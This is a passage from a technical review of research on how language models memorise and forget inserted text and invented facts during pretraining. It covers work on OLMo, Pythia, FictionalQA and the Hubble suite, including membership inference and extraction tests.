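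The loss on recited sequences had diverged from the loss on controls by about step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences by about step 1,000. Eichin and colleagues see this as a sign that much memorisation happens very early, but that is hard to believe for recollected sequences. One pass through the deduplicated Pile takes nearly 99,000 steps, so the model had trained on only about 1% of the data by step 1,000. Even a sequence with five copies would have had only about a 5% chance of appearing by then.

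The model must have learned to predict most of these sequences from other text, probably including near-copies. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that rare sequences often only seem memorised. It may also explain why other training data did not erase the recollected sequences, since some of that data may have reinforced them.

Early memorisation is more plausible for heavily repeated text, because many copies can appear in the first few thousand training steps. This is consistent with the finding that later checkpoints memorise more, since Huang and colleagues gave each checkpoint of a model the same number of new copies. Eichin and colleagues also found that memorisation developed alongside basic grammar, which fits Huang and colleagues' conclusion that memorisation relies on general language ability.

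The two studies differ more on whether memorised text can be removed. Huang and colleagues expected this to be very difficult without harming the model, because the memorised information is spread across many tokens and layers. They tested existing removal methods on a small model and found that slightly altered prompts often recovered the text. For two of the methods, the share of 50-token continuations that the model could still reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%.

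Eichin and colleagues set the parameters most involved in memorisation to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, changing as few as one parameter in 50,000 stopped it from reproducing the memorised sequences, with only a small increase in loss on the controls. Suppressing memorised text may therefore do less damage than Huang and colleagues feared. But Eichin and colleagues tested only the original prompts, so altered prompts might still recover the text.

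## Invented facts in OLMo's training data

Huang and colleagues tested whether Pythia would reproduce inserted passages word for word, but people who ask a language model a question usually want a fact and don't need it in a particular wording. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented people, places and governments into the training data of OLMo, AI2's first family of open models. After every training step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the invented facts.

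### Passages, probes and schedules

GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, led by a prime minister called Zorgon and a deputy called Calidus. Each passage comes with 15 probes, sentences that end with a name or short phrase from the passage. The score is the log-probability that the model gives to this ending. Five probes repeat a sentence from the passage, five paraphrase one, and five are meant to require information from several sentences. These are shortened probes for the Mars passage:

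| Probe | Beginning | Ending to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | Mars underwent significant political reform under | Zorgon's leadership |
| Paraphrase | Mars experienced substantial political transformation during | Zorgon's leadership |
| Combination | Diplomacy with Jupiter's moons led to a formal agreement called | the Mars–Ganymede Pact |

The last probe requires the model to connect a sentence about embassies on two of Jupiter's moons with another about the pact. Some combination probes require less, such as one that only rearranges a single sentence about the Martian democratic system.

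Chang and colleagues divided the passages among three schedules:

- Identical copies: 40 passages appeared ten times each, 100 training steps apart.
- Paraphrases: 40 passages appeared ten times at the same intervals, in different words each time.
- Single copy: 40 passages appeared once, at the start.

Each batch contained about 4.2 million tokens, so a repeated passage recurred every 420 million tokens. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, the interval was at most 12.8 million tokens.

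The researchers resumed training the 7B and 1B models from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted the passages into the training data. AI2 had published Adam's running averages with the checkpoints, so training could resume without the disruption that Huang and colleagues had to repair in Pythia. Every run used the same stretch of OLMo's corpus, which none of the checkpoints had trained on. After 1,000 steps with insertions, training continued for 1,500 steps on ordinary data.

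### Measuring the gain and what remains of it

Training on a passage raises the log-probability of its probes, and training on other text then lowers it. Chang and colleagues call the immediate gain from one copy its effectivity:

effectivity = highest log-probability in the 50 steps after the copy − log-probability just before the copy

The window covers 50 steps because a copy still affects later updates through Adam's running average of the gradient, which keeps 90% of its previous value at each step. After 50 steps, about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) of the copy's contribution remains.

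Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

retainability = (log-probability t steps after the last peak − log-probability before the first copy) / (log-probability at the last peak − log-probability before the first copy)

Suppose "Zorgon's leadership" has a log-probability of −12 before the model trains on the passage. The first copy raises it to −10.5, an effectivity of 1.5. After ten copies, the log-probability peaks at −7, a total gain of 5. If it has dropped to −10.25 a thousand steps later, 1.75 of the gain remains, so the retainability is 1.75 / 5 = 0.35.

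Picking the highest of 50 noisy readings slightly inflates the gain. It also exaggerates the start of the decline, since lower readings usually follow an unusually high one.

### Rise and decay

The log-probability jumped after each copy and then declined until the next. The decline reversed only part of the jump, so the gains accumulated over ten copies. The gains were largest for the original sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations.

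The 7B model gained more from each copy than the 1B model, even when both started from the same learning rate. However, the 7B checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining gained no more per copy than the one with 170 billion. The later checkpoint's lower learning rate could have hidden an improvement, so Chang and colleagues trained all three 7B checkpoints again at one constant rate, using smaller batches to save compute. The later checkpoints still had no advantage. The researchers suggest that long training improves a model's knowledge because the model encounters more facts more often, not because it becomes better at learning them.

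Retainability fell roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic time scale:

fall in retainability between steps t₁ and t₂ = a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The slope a is the decay constant. It was 0.25 for the 7B checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, with identical copies and same-sentence probes. Chang and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but their other figures imply that it is 10. They estimate that the line reaches zero where the logarithm of the number of tokens is 11.02. In base 10, that is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. With natural logarithms, it would be only 61,000 tokens, which is less than one batch. The decay constant must be in base 10 too, because a line that falls by 0.25 for every factor of ten and reaches zero at 25,000 steps starts at about 1.1 after one step, which is close to 1, the value of retainability at the peak.

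The model therefore loses a quarter of its original gain each time the number of steps since the peak grows tenfold. On this line, it keeps about 85% of the gain after 10 steps, 60% after 100 and 35% after 1,000.

### Identical copies, paraphrases and new explanations

The table gives decay constants for the 7B checkpoint at 500 billion tokens. A larger number means faster forgetting.

| Probe | Identical copies, batch of 2,048 | Paraphrases, batch of 2,048 | Identical copies, batch of 128 | Paraphrases, batch of 128 |
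|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Combination | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With the original batch size, the gains from paraphrases faded a little more slowly. This advantage disappeared with small batches, and in the 1B model, at about the same point in training, the gains from paraphrases faded faster on two of the three kinds of probe. The two schedules also used different passages, which the researchers assigned by number rather than at random.

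Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases did on all three kinds of probe, including the paraphrased probes, but the gains were similar by the end of the measurements. Chang and colleagues argue that slower forgetting of paraphrased text helps to explain why deduplication improves models, but the similar final gains only weakly support this.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, report that paraphrases help only at smaller batch sizes. This may be why paraphrases made a large difference in some earlier experiments with invented biographies. Their experiments used 36 real computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in OLMo 2's training data. They also had a language model explain each document's content as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers.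 Every version of the training data used the same number of tokens for the documents' content. The table gives results for OLMo 2 7B under conditions close to its original pretraining.

| Inserted text | Log-probability of phrases from the original | Correct answers on stated facts | Correct answers on inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
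| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and new forms | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New forms only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Training on paraphrases did no better than repeating the original documents. The new forms helped, even though they contain the answers' exact wording less often than the originals do. Training only on the new forms gave the most correct answers but the smallest gain on the original phrases, so the best schedule for learning facts can be the worst for learning their wording. However, the model that wrote the new forms may have added useful background, and OLMo 2 1B gained little from the new forms.

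### The learnability threshold

Chang and colleagues use the point where the decay line reaches zero to explain why models often know little about rare subjects. If a fact appears too rarely, everything the model gained from one appearance fades before the next, so the gains never accumulate, however long training continues. They define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between appearances at which the gains can still accumulate. If the threshold is 105 billion tokens, a fact needs about 24 evenly spaced appearances in a run of 2.5 trillion tokens.

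The researchers measured the decay for about 1,500 steps and extrapolated the rest. The zero point, at 25,000 steps, is some 16 times further out, and small errors move it a long way. With the same starting point, a slope of 0.20 instead of 0.25 would put it at more than 300,000 steps.

The threshold also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Chang and colleagues describe the decay as a power law, but a power law never reaches zero, so it would give no such threshold. A power law that matches their line at 10 and 1,000 steps stays within 0.06 of it between those points. At 25,000 steps, where their line reaches zero, 19% of the gain would remain under the power law.

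Even if the line is right, a fact becomes hard to learn long before the interval between copies reaches the threshold. If the remaining gains from successive copies simply add up, a copy every 100 steps brings the total to about 28 times the gain from one copy before it levels off. With a copy every 1,000 steps, the total levels off at 3.4 times, and with one every 10,000 steps, which is still well within the threshold, at 1.1 times.

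The estimate also depends on batch size. With 128 examples per batch instead of 2,048, each copy had a larger immediate effect, but the gains faded faster and the estimated zero point fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Chang and colleagues conclude that large batches help models learn rare facts. However, most of this 37-fold drop occurs because the smaller batches contain a sixteenth as many tokens. Measured in steps, the zero point falls only from 25,000 to about 11,000. If a fact has a fixed frequency in the corpus, smaller batches do leave more steps between its appearances, but each appearance also has a larger effect. The small-batch runs were also unusual in that they started without Adam's averages and, according to the description of the design, 120 of the 128 examples in the first batch opened with an invented passage.

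Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the real threshold may differ from their estimates, partly because a corpus contains related facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) also suggests that earlier exposure matters. It trained finished models further on documents about various entities, and the models repeatedly learned and forgot facts about common entities but learned almost nothing lasting about rare ones. *Train Once, Answer All* takes a more direct approach by adjusting the frequency of four of Chang and colleagues' passages while training is under way.

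The threshold may also depend on the test. Chang and colleagues did not check whether OLMo could state the facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrased sentences about 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could supply the answer. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to supply answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise correct ones declined more gradually. A fact might therefore appear often enough for a model to recognise it but not to recall it.

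### Whether later checkpoints learn less

Chang and colleagues found no improvement in fact learning at later checkpoints. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, went further and reported a decline. Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers of a transformer, each of which computes a weighted sum of thousands of stored vectors:

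output = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

The weights c depend on the input, and earlier research suggests that the vectors v store factual knowledge. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of each weight over 2,000 training examples and converted the averages into shares p that add up to 1. They then calculated:

entropy of a layer = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ)

Knowledge entropy is the entropy summed over all layers. It is highest when a model uses all its vectors equally. For example, four vectors with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.17.

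Knowledge entropy fell steadily during OLMo's pretraining. Vectors with larger weights also receive larger updates, so Kim and colleagues suspect that late checkpoints store new facts by overwriting a narrower set of vectors. But the fall was very small, less than 1% in the 1B model, where knowledge entropy stayed between about 143 and 144.

To measure learning, they trained OLMo checkpoints on 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts with 130 of the fictional passages mixed in. Seventy of the passages appeared in ten paraphrased versions each, and the other sixty appeared once. The table shows how much the probes' log-probability improved for the 1B model, as a percentage of its starting value.

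| Learning rate | Step 118,000 | Step 369,000 | Step 554,000 | Step 738,000 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| 0.0004 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| 0.001 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 |

At a learning rate of 0.0004, which the main experiments used, the final checkpoint learned about a quarter less than the earliest. It also lost more of its existing ability, with performance on six standard tests falling by 19.5%, compared with 10.5% for the earliest. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the final checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest.

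The decline may therefore come largely from restarting training at a learning rate of 0.0004. OLMo 1B's own learning rate was close to that at the earliest of these checkpoints, but it had fallen to 0.00023 by 1.5 trillion tokens, about halfway through training, and it continued to fall. The restart hardly changes the learning rate for the earliest checkpoint but raises it sharply for the final one.

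Kim and colleagues also tested their explanation by scaling up the parameters behind the less active half of the weights in the final checkpoint. The altered model learned more and forgot less, but it did not match a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same alteration made earlier checkpoints perform worse. This experiment is better evidence than the 0.94 correlation they report between entropy and learning across checkpoints, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

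*LMEnt* (2025) provides some evidence against a decline. It tested a model every 20,000 steps and found that the model acquired the most facts in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. Those facts were already in the corpus, so the model could build on earlier appearances.

These results don't contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that later Pythia checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of inserted text. Their latest checkpoint had trained on about 168 billion tokens, roughly as many as the earliest in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues suggest that fact learning improves until a model reaches a stable state, at around 500 billion tokens for OLMo 1B, and Pythia's training ends before that. Chang and colleagues also measured gains in log-probability, whereas Huang and colleagues measured how much text the model reproduced. A later checkpoint already predicts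 ordinary language better, so the same gain in log-probability is more likely to make the correct word its top prediction.

### Sudden jumps in fact learning

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found frequency thresholds without extrapolating a decay curve. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and varied the wording and order of the sentences every time a biography appeared. They trained models with Pythia's architecture from scratch on a mixture of these biographies and web text, and tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right answer.

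The mixing ratio is the biographies' share of the training tokens. The table gives results for models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. Random guessing scores about 0.4%.

| Mixing ratio | 10–20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a ratio of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

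The clearest evidence comes from a model with 410 million parameters, which learned more when Gu and colleagues discarded some of the biographies. They kept the mixing ratio at 20% and the training length at 32 billion tokens, so each remaining person appeared more often. The middle columns are rough estimates based on the dataset's size.

| Biographies in training | Appearances of each | Tokens between appearances | Accuracy |
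|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 50 | 640 million | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 400 million | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 89 | 360 million | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 320 million | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 200 | 160 million | 23.5% |

The accuracies apparently count all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies the researchers had discarded. If so, the last figure means that the model learned nearly all the facts in its data. Accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 40% when appearances went from 80 to 89, but the number of appearances alone cannot explain the rise. When the researchers kept all the biographies and trained four times as long, each appeared about 200 times, and accuracy remained near zero. The deciding factor was the interval between appearances, which was still 640 million tokens in the longer run.

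Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by limited capacity. A model that cannot store everything lowers its average loss most by storing whatever saves the most loss per unit of capacity. A frequent fact saves more than a rare one. Below a certain frequency, the model does better to spend the capacity on web text, and since all the biographies are equally frequent, they cross this line together. If loss on web text falls with model size M in proportion to M^(−α), the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

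threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

With α estimated at 0.283, the predicted exponent was 1.283. In a test with biographies that appeared at different frequencies, the exponent was 1.152, so a model ten times as large could learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare.

This account and Chang and colleagues' both predict that a fact can be too rare to learn, however long the model trains. The mechanisms may be related, since a model with little spare capacity might overwrite rare facts sooner. But the results on batch size disagree. Gu and colleagues found similar accuracy with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 examples, and slightly higher accuracy with smaller batches at the higher mixing ratios. This counts against the claim that large batches help models learn rare facts.

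Real corpora would rarely produce such visible jumps, because their facts differ in frequency and difficulty and would cross the threshold at different times.

### Separating facts from style

Chang and colleagues held out none of their passages as controls, so some of the gains could come from the style the passages share. The instructions to GPT-4 required every sentence to start and end with a name, so a model could learn to expect a name at the end of a probe without learning which one. The passages inserted once provide a partial check. Their probes became less probable again while the other 80 passages were still appearing in training, so a shared style cannot have been the main cause of the gains.

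Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built *FictionalQA*, a dataset that allows a proper comparison. GPT-4o invented 100 events, outlined each one and turned the outlines into news articles, social media posts, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers tested models only on the questions GPT-4o could not answer without reading the documents. They then further trained already trained Llama and Gemma models on a mix of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text.

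In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two-thirds of the events and held out the rest. The table shows the model's accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training data (1,984 questions) | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Held-out events (1,052 questions) | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

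The two gains differ by only half a point, well within chance variation. Without the held-out events, the entire 13.4-point gain would look as if the model had learned the facts.

Poor answer options explain part of the gain. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, including some that asked for a person's name, and the untrained model often chose it. Of the questions the model got right only after training, it had previously chosen this option in 26% of those about trained events and 30% of those about held-out events. The model may also have learned what kind of answer such questions usually have, and the invented events may overlap more than the researchers intended.

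Other measurements suggest that the models did learn some facts. Their predictions on unseen documents improved slightly more when the training data included other documents about the same events. The fiction in these experiments also made up a much larger share of the training data than inserted text usually does in pretraining, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether a share of 0.0005% would have any measurable effect.

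They also trained models on the outlines alone, which list each event's people, places and other details. The models memorised the outlines almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. One reason may be that training used only about 66 outlines, so each recurred far more often than the documents did. Gu and colleagues had more success adding compact text to ordinary prose. They supplemented Wikipedia biographies with short records of each person's name, birth date and occupation while keeping the overall mixing ratio at 10%. When the records amounted to 30% of the biographies' original length, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

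## Hubble: models trained with and without inserted text

Chang and colleagues could follow forgetting for only about 1,500 training steps, because they inserted their text into a short continuation of an existing run. For *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with and without inserted text. Their group includes all three designers of the random-string data watermarks.

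The core of the Hubble suite is eight models built on the architecture of Meta's Llama 3. They have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each of these four combinations has a standard model, trained on ordinary web text, and a perturbed model, trained on almost the same text in the same order plus the insertions. The standard model therefore serves as a counterfactual model for every inserted text. Training an 8B model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 GPU hours, compared with 1,130 for a 1B model, and most of the side experiments use the smaller size.

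### What the perturbed models trained on

Wei and colleagues chose text that represents three risks of memorisation.

| Risk | Inserted text |
|---|---|
| Copyright | Passages of 1,000 characters from popular and little-read Project Gutenberg books and from recent Wikipedia articles; one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases |
| Privacy | Biographies of invented people; openings of cases from the European Court of Human Rights; chats under random usernames |
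| Contaminated tests | Questions with their answers from five standard benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions) and PopQA (trivia), and from two newer ones |

Hubble randomly assigned each text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, though the smaller datasets used only some of these counts. The texts with no copies are the held-out controls, and they are about as numerous as all the inserted texts together. About ten times as many texts have one copy as have 256, because a weak effect takes a larger sample to detect. Even so, the texts with 256 copies account for about half of all the copies.

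The repetition counts would be wrong if the corpus already contained some of these texts. For every text longer than 10 tokens, the researchers searched the corpus and deleted the documents that matched. They searched for texts of up to 40 tokens in full and split longer ones into overlapping stretches of half the text's length, so a 200-token passage became 100-token stretches starting every 50 tokens. This removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the corpus. Short test questions might match too many documents, so they dropped any question that already occurred in the corpus. Near-copies with scattered changes could survive this search, but the standard models were trained on them too.

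The training program joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens, which often splits ordinary documents. To insert a copy, the researchers picked a random sequence, placed the copy in a gap between two documents and trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the copy. No sequence received more than one insertion, so the model could not copy an inserted text from earlier in the same sequence, as it could with the traps in CroissantLLM.

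The copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. A batch of 1,024 sequences contains on average 17 insertions in the smaller corpus and 3.4 in the larger. The insertions did not noticeably harm the models' performance on general benchmarks.

### Dilution

The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one, and both received the same insertions. A text with 16 copies therefore recurs at very different intervals:

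100 billion tokens / 16 copies = one copy per 6.25 billion tokens

500 billion tokens / 16 copies = one copy per 31.25 billion tokens

The intervals are about 3,000 and 14,900 training steps. A model would keep about 23% of the gain from one copy after 3,000 steps and 6% after 14,900, based on the decay line Chang and colleagues fitted for OLMo 7B. These figures are extrapolated, but they illustrate why the wider spacing should matter.

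On nearly all tasks, memorisation in the 8B models rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a way to reduce the risks of sensitive data, because a password that occurs once is safer in a large corpus than in a small one.

The advice depends on where the extra text comes from. Doubling the size of a web crawl may also double the number of copies of a widely posted phone number, leaving its frequency unchanged. The experiment compares only two corpus sizes. It shows that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus, but not whether five times as many copies would exactly offset a corpus five times as large.

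### Detection by repetition count and model size

Random assignment makes Hubble a fair test for membership inference. The table gives the AUC of log-likelihood alone for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The standard model was not trained on the inserted texts, so its figures indicate how much the AUC can vary by chance.

| Text | Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
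|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-read books | 1B perturbed | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| | 8B perturbed | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| | 8B standard | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.540 | 0.545 |
| Invented biographies | 1B perturbed | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| | 8B perturbed | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | 8B standard | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.486 | 0.516 |
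| MMLU questions | 1B perturbed | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.575 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| | 8B perturbed | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | 8B standard | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.512 | 0.459 | 0.476 |

A single copy is almost undetectable. On the book passages, the 8B perturbed model reached an AUC of 0.539, but the standard model reached 0.522 without training on them. Most of the apparent signal therefore comes from chance differences between the inserted and held-out passages. With 64 copies, the 8B perturbed model's scores separate the two groups almost perfectly.

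The larger model needed roughly a quarter as many copies as the smaller one to reach a similar AUC. For book passages, its AUC was 0.732 with 16 copies, while the smaller model's was 0.730 with 64. The other two kinds of text follow a similar pattern. Developers usually enlarge models and corpora together, so the benefit of dilution may largely disappear in practice. Depth had a smaller effect. Wei and colleagues trained 1B models with 8, 16 and 32 layers and about the same number of parameters, and the deeper models memorised slightly more.

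Another score, Min-K%++, did better at intermediate numbers of copies. Like Min-K% Prob, it averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens in a text, but it first adjusts each one for the spread of the model's predictions at that point. For MMLU questions with 16 copies, it raised the 8B model's AUC from 0.857 to 0.943. For book passages with 256 copies, it did worse than plain log-likelihood (0.949 against 1.000), perhaps because the adjustment becomes unstable when the model is nearly certain of every token.

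These results also help explain why the traps in CroissantLLM were so hard to detect. The most repeated traps occurred once per 1.5 billion tokens on average. At nearly that rate (256 copies in 500 billion tokens), Hubble's 1B model reached an AUC of 0.999, while CroissantLLM, which is about the same size, reached only 0.611 with loss alone. But CroissantLLM's traps were crowded into single books, so many copies shared a window, and windows containing a trap occurred only about once per 15 billion tokens. As that rate would predict, CroissantLLM's AUC lies between Hubble's 0.552 at one copy per 31 billion tokens and 0.730 at one per 7.8 billion. The texts and corpora differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it supports the view that extra copies within a window add little.

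### Two thresholds for the same passages

The number of copies needed for a model to memorise a passage depends on how memorisation is measured. Wei and colleagues applied two tests to the Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens. In the first, they compared the average log-likelihood of the passages. In the second, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 100 exactly.

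Log-likelihood showed a statistically significant effect with 4 copies, while the extraction test began to show one only at 16 copies.

The gap is unsurprising, because extraction fails at the first wrong token. If the model's top prediction is correct 95% of the time, independently at each position, the chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. At 99%, the chance is 37%. A model's predictions can therefore improve a great deal during training before it reproduces any complete passages, and a small further improvement then lets it reproduce many.

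The paraphrase pairs gave a threshold similar to that of log-likelihood. The two sentences in each pair have the same meaning, and only one, chosen at random, went into the training data. A model with no memory of the pair should prefer the inserted sentence half the time. The models preferred it more often than that with as few as 4 copies in the training data.

Wei and colleagues also expected models to remember passages from popular books better, because people discuss those books so much online. The 1B models showed no noticeable difference and the 8B models only a slight one.

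### Early and late insertion

To study placement, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens. Two received all the insertions in the first or second half of training, and four received them in a single quarter. The total number of copies stayed the same, so a text with 256 copies recurred every 98 million tokens in the quarter runs, instead of every 391 million when the copies were spread over the whole run.

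When all the insertions came in the first quarter of training, these tests found no memorisation in the finished model. In checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps, the log-likelihood of Wikipedia passages with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked when insertion stopped and then declined. The remaining three quarters of training lasted 36,000 steps, or 75 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues had estimated that a gain would vanish after 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens in their larger batches, so the results are broadly consistent.

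Insertions in the last quarter led to more memorisation than the same copies spread over the whole run. Those copies were both later and closer together, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of timing and spacing. The contrast between the first and last quarters is better evidence that placement matters, because the copies were equally dense in both. It held even though the learning rate in the last quarter was at most about a quarter of its peak. In fine-tuning, Schwarzschild and colleagues had found that a falling learning rate could make late copies the weakest. The coin-flip experiments in OLMo 2's mid-training test this directly.

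Wei and colleagues suggest that developers place sensitive data early in training. This requires knowing which data is sensitive, and a developer who knows that could often remove it instead. Early placement makes more sense for text that is useful for learning the language but should not be reproduced by the finished model, such as copyrighted books. Early placement does not protect data in the early checkpoints if the developer publishes them too.

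### Biographies and what an attacker already knows

The invented biographies all follow one template. In one, Dora Sloan is from the United States and was born in Phoenix, Arizona. The text then gives her college, birth date, email address, occupation and a 32-character identifier. Wei and colleagues drew the details from YAGO, a database of real-world facts, so that the names, birthplaces and universities suit each person's nationality.

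They then imagined attackers who want one detail, such as Dora's college, and already know different amounts about her.

| What the attacker knows | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| All the other details | The whole biography, with each candidate college filled in |
| The details that come earlier in the text | The biography up to the college |
| Name and nationality | The first sentence and the start of the sentence about her college |
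| Name only | The start of the sentence about her college, with her full name |

An attacker can either compare the probabilities of several candidate answers or have the model write the answer, which was harder. When the attacker had the most background information, attacks on the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always succeeded with 16 or more copies of the inserted text. They succeeded much less often when the attacker knew only the name.

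The models also reproduced some details more accurately than others. With only the name and nationality in the prompt, they were less accurate on details later in a biography, probably because the prompt skipped more of the original text. Email addresses were an exception, and the models could reproduce them accurately in every version of the attack. In the example, the address starts with Dora's first name, which may give the model a clue. The models had clearly stored the identifier, because they could write it out when given the preceding biography, but with only the name they continued with a generic statement about the person.

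Even the standard models could often guess a nationality from a name, so a correct answer doesn't always come from memory. The perturbed models also gave higher probabilities to held-out biographies than the standard models, because they had learned the template from the inserted ones. As in the *FictionalQA* experiments, without held-out texts this increase would have looked like memory of particular people.

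The chats test whether a model can reveal information that its training data only implies. Each participant had an assigned persona. For example, the user FloodBassoon371 is a dancer who can't stand country music. The training data included the chats but not the persona descriptions. When Wei and colleagues gave the 8B model a username and asked it to pick the right persona from ten, it did little better than chance. When they gave it a persona and asked it to pick the matching username, it was right in 34% of cases for chats that appeared 64 times in the smaller corpus. Asking in only one way can therefore miss information that the model would reveal if asked in another.

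### Paraphrased biographies

Wei and colleagues also trained two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the training data for these models, they replaced the identical copies of each invented biography with different paraphrases. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and a program checked that each one still contained every detail.

When the attacker knew everything except one detail, accuracy on the 8B model was 100% with identical copies and 89% with paraphrases. The prompt in this attack closely matches the original biography, which favours identical copies. When the attacker knew only the name, the model trained on paraphrases revealed more at high repetition counts, apparently because it had learned to connect the details with the person instead of with the preceding sentences.

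Model size also mattered. Attacks that had the model generate the answer extracted nothing from the 1B model trained on paraphrases, which is consistent with the mixed results for paraphrases in the OLMo experiments.

The known repetition counts also make Hubble useful for testing unlearning methods, which are meant to remove particular information from a trained model. Wei and colleagues took the book passages and biographies inserted 256 times and tried to erase half of them from the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. All three methods also damaged the model's memory of the other half.

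### Contaminated test questions

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, accuracy on PopQA and two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and PIQA, rose after a single copy of a question. This is consistent with the near-chance membership results because accuracy is an average over many questions, and where two answers are almost equally probable, a tiny change can make the model choose the right one. A higher average does not show which questions the model trained on.

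The improvement rarely extended to other questions from the same benchmark. The perturbed models did slightly better than the standard ones on held-out questions from PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag, but worse on those from other versions of HellaSwag and from WinoGrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a sentence refers to.

WinoGrande questions come in pairs that differ by a word or so and have opposite answers. In an invented example, "The vase didn't fit in the box because the ___ was too big", the answer is the vase, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer is the box. Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence of each pair into the training data. The models then did worse on the other sentence than on questions whose counterparts they had never trained on, presumably because they recalled the answer they had memorised.

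Memory of the answers did not carry over to a new format either. Some WinoGrande questions were inserted as complete sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When tested in the other format, the models did worse on inserted questions than on unseen ones. For questions inserted as multiple choice, accuracy on the sentence version could fall as the number of copies rose. Training on paraphrased MMLU questions had no measurable benefit, since both models trained on them answered the original questions at chance level.

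One of the newer benchmarks, ELLie, which tests whether models can fill in words that a sentence leaves out, could not be used to measure dilution. The standard models scored near zero, while the perturbed models scored above 50% even on held-out questions. Many ELLie questions share the same opening sentence, and random assignment had put some of them in training and held out others, so the held-out questions were not real controls. Avoiding this problem requires keeping related texts together during random assignment.

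### Checking for interference

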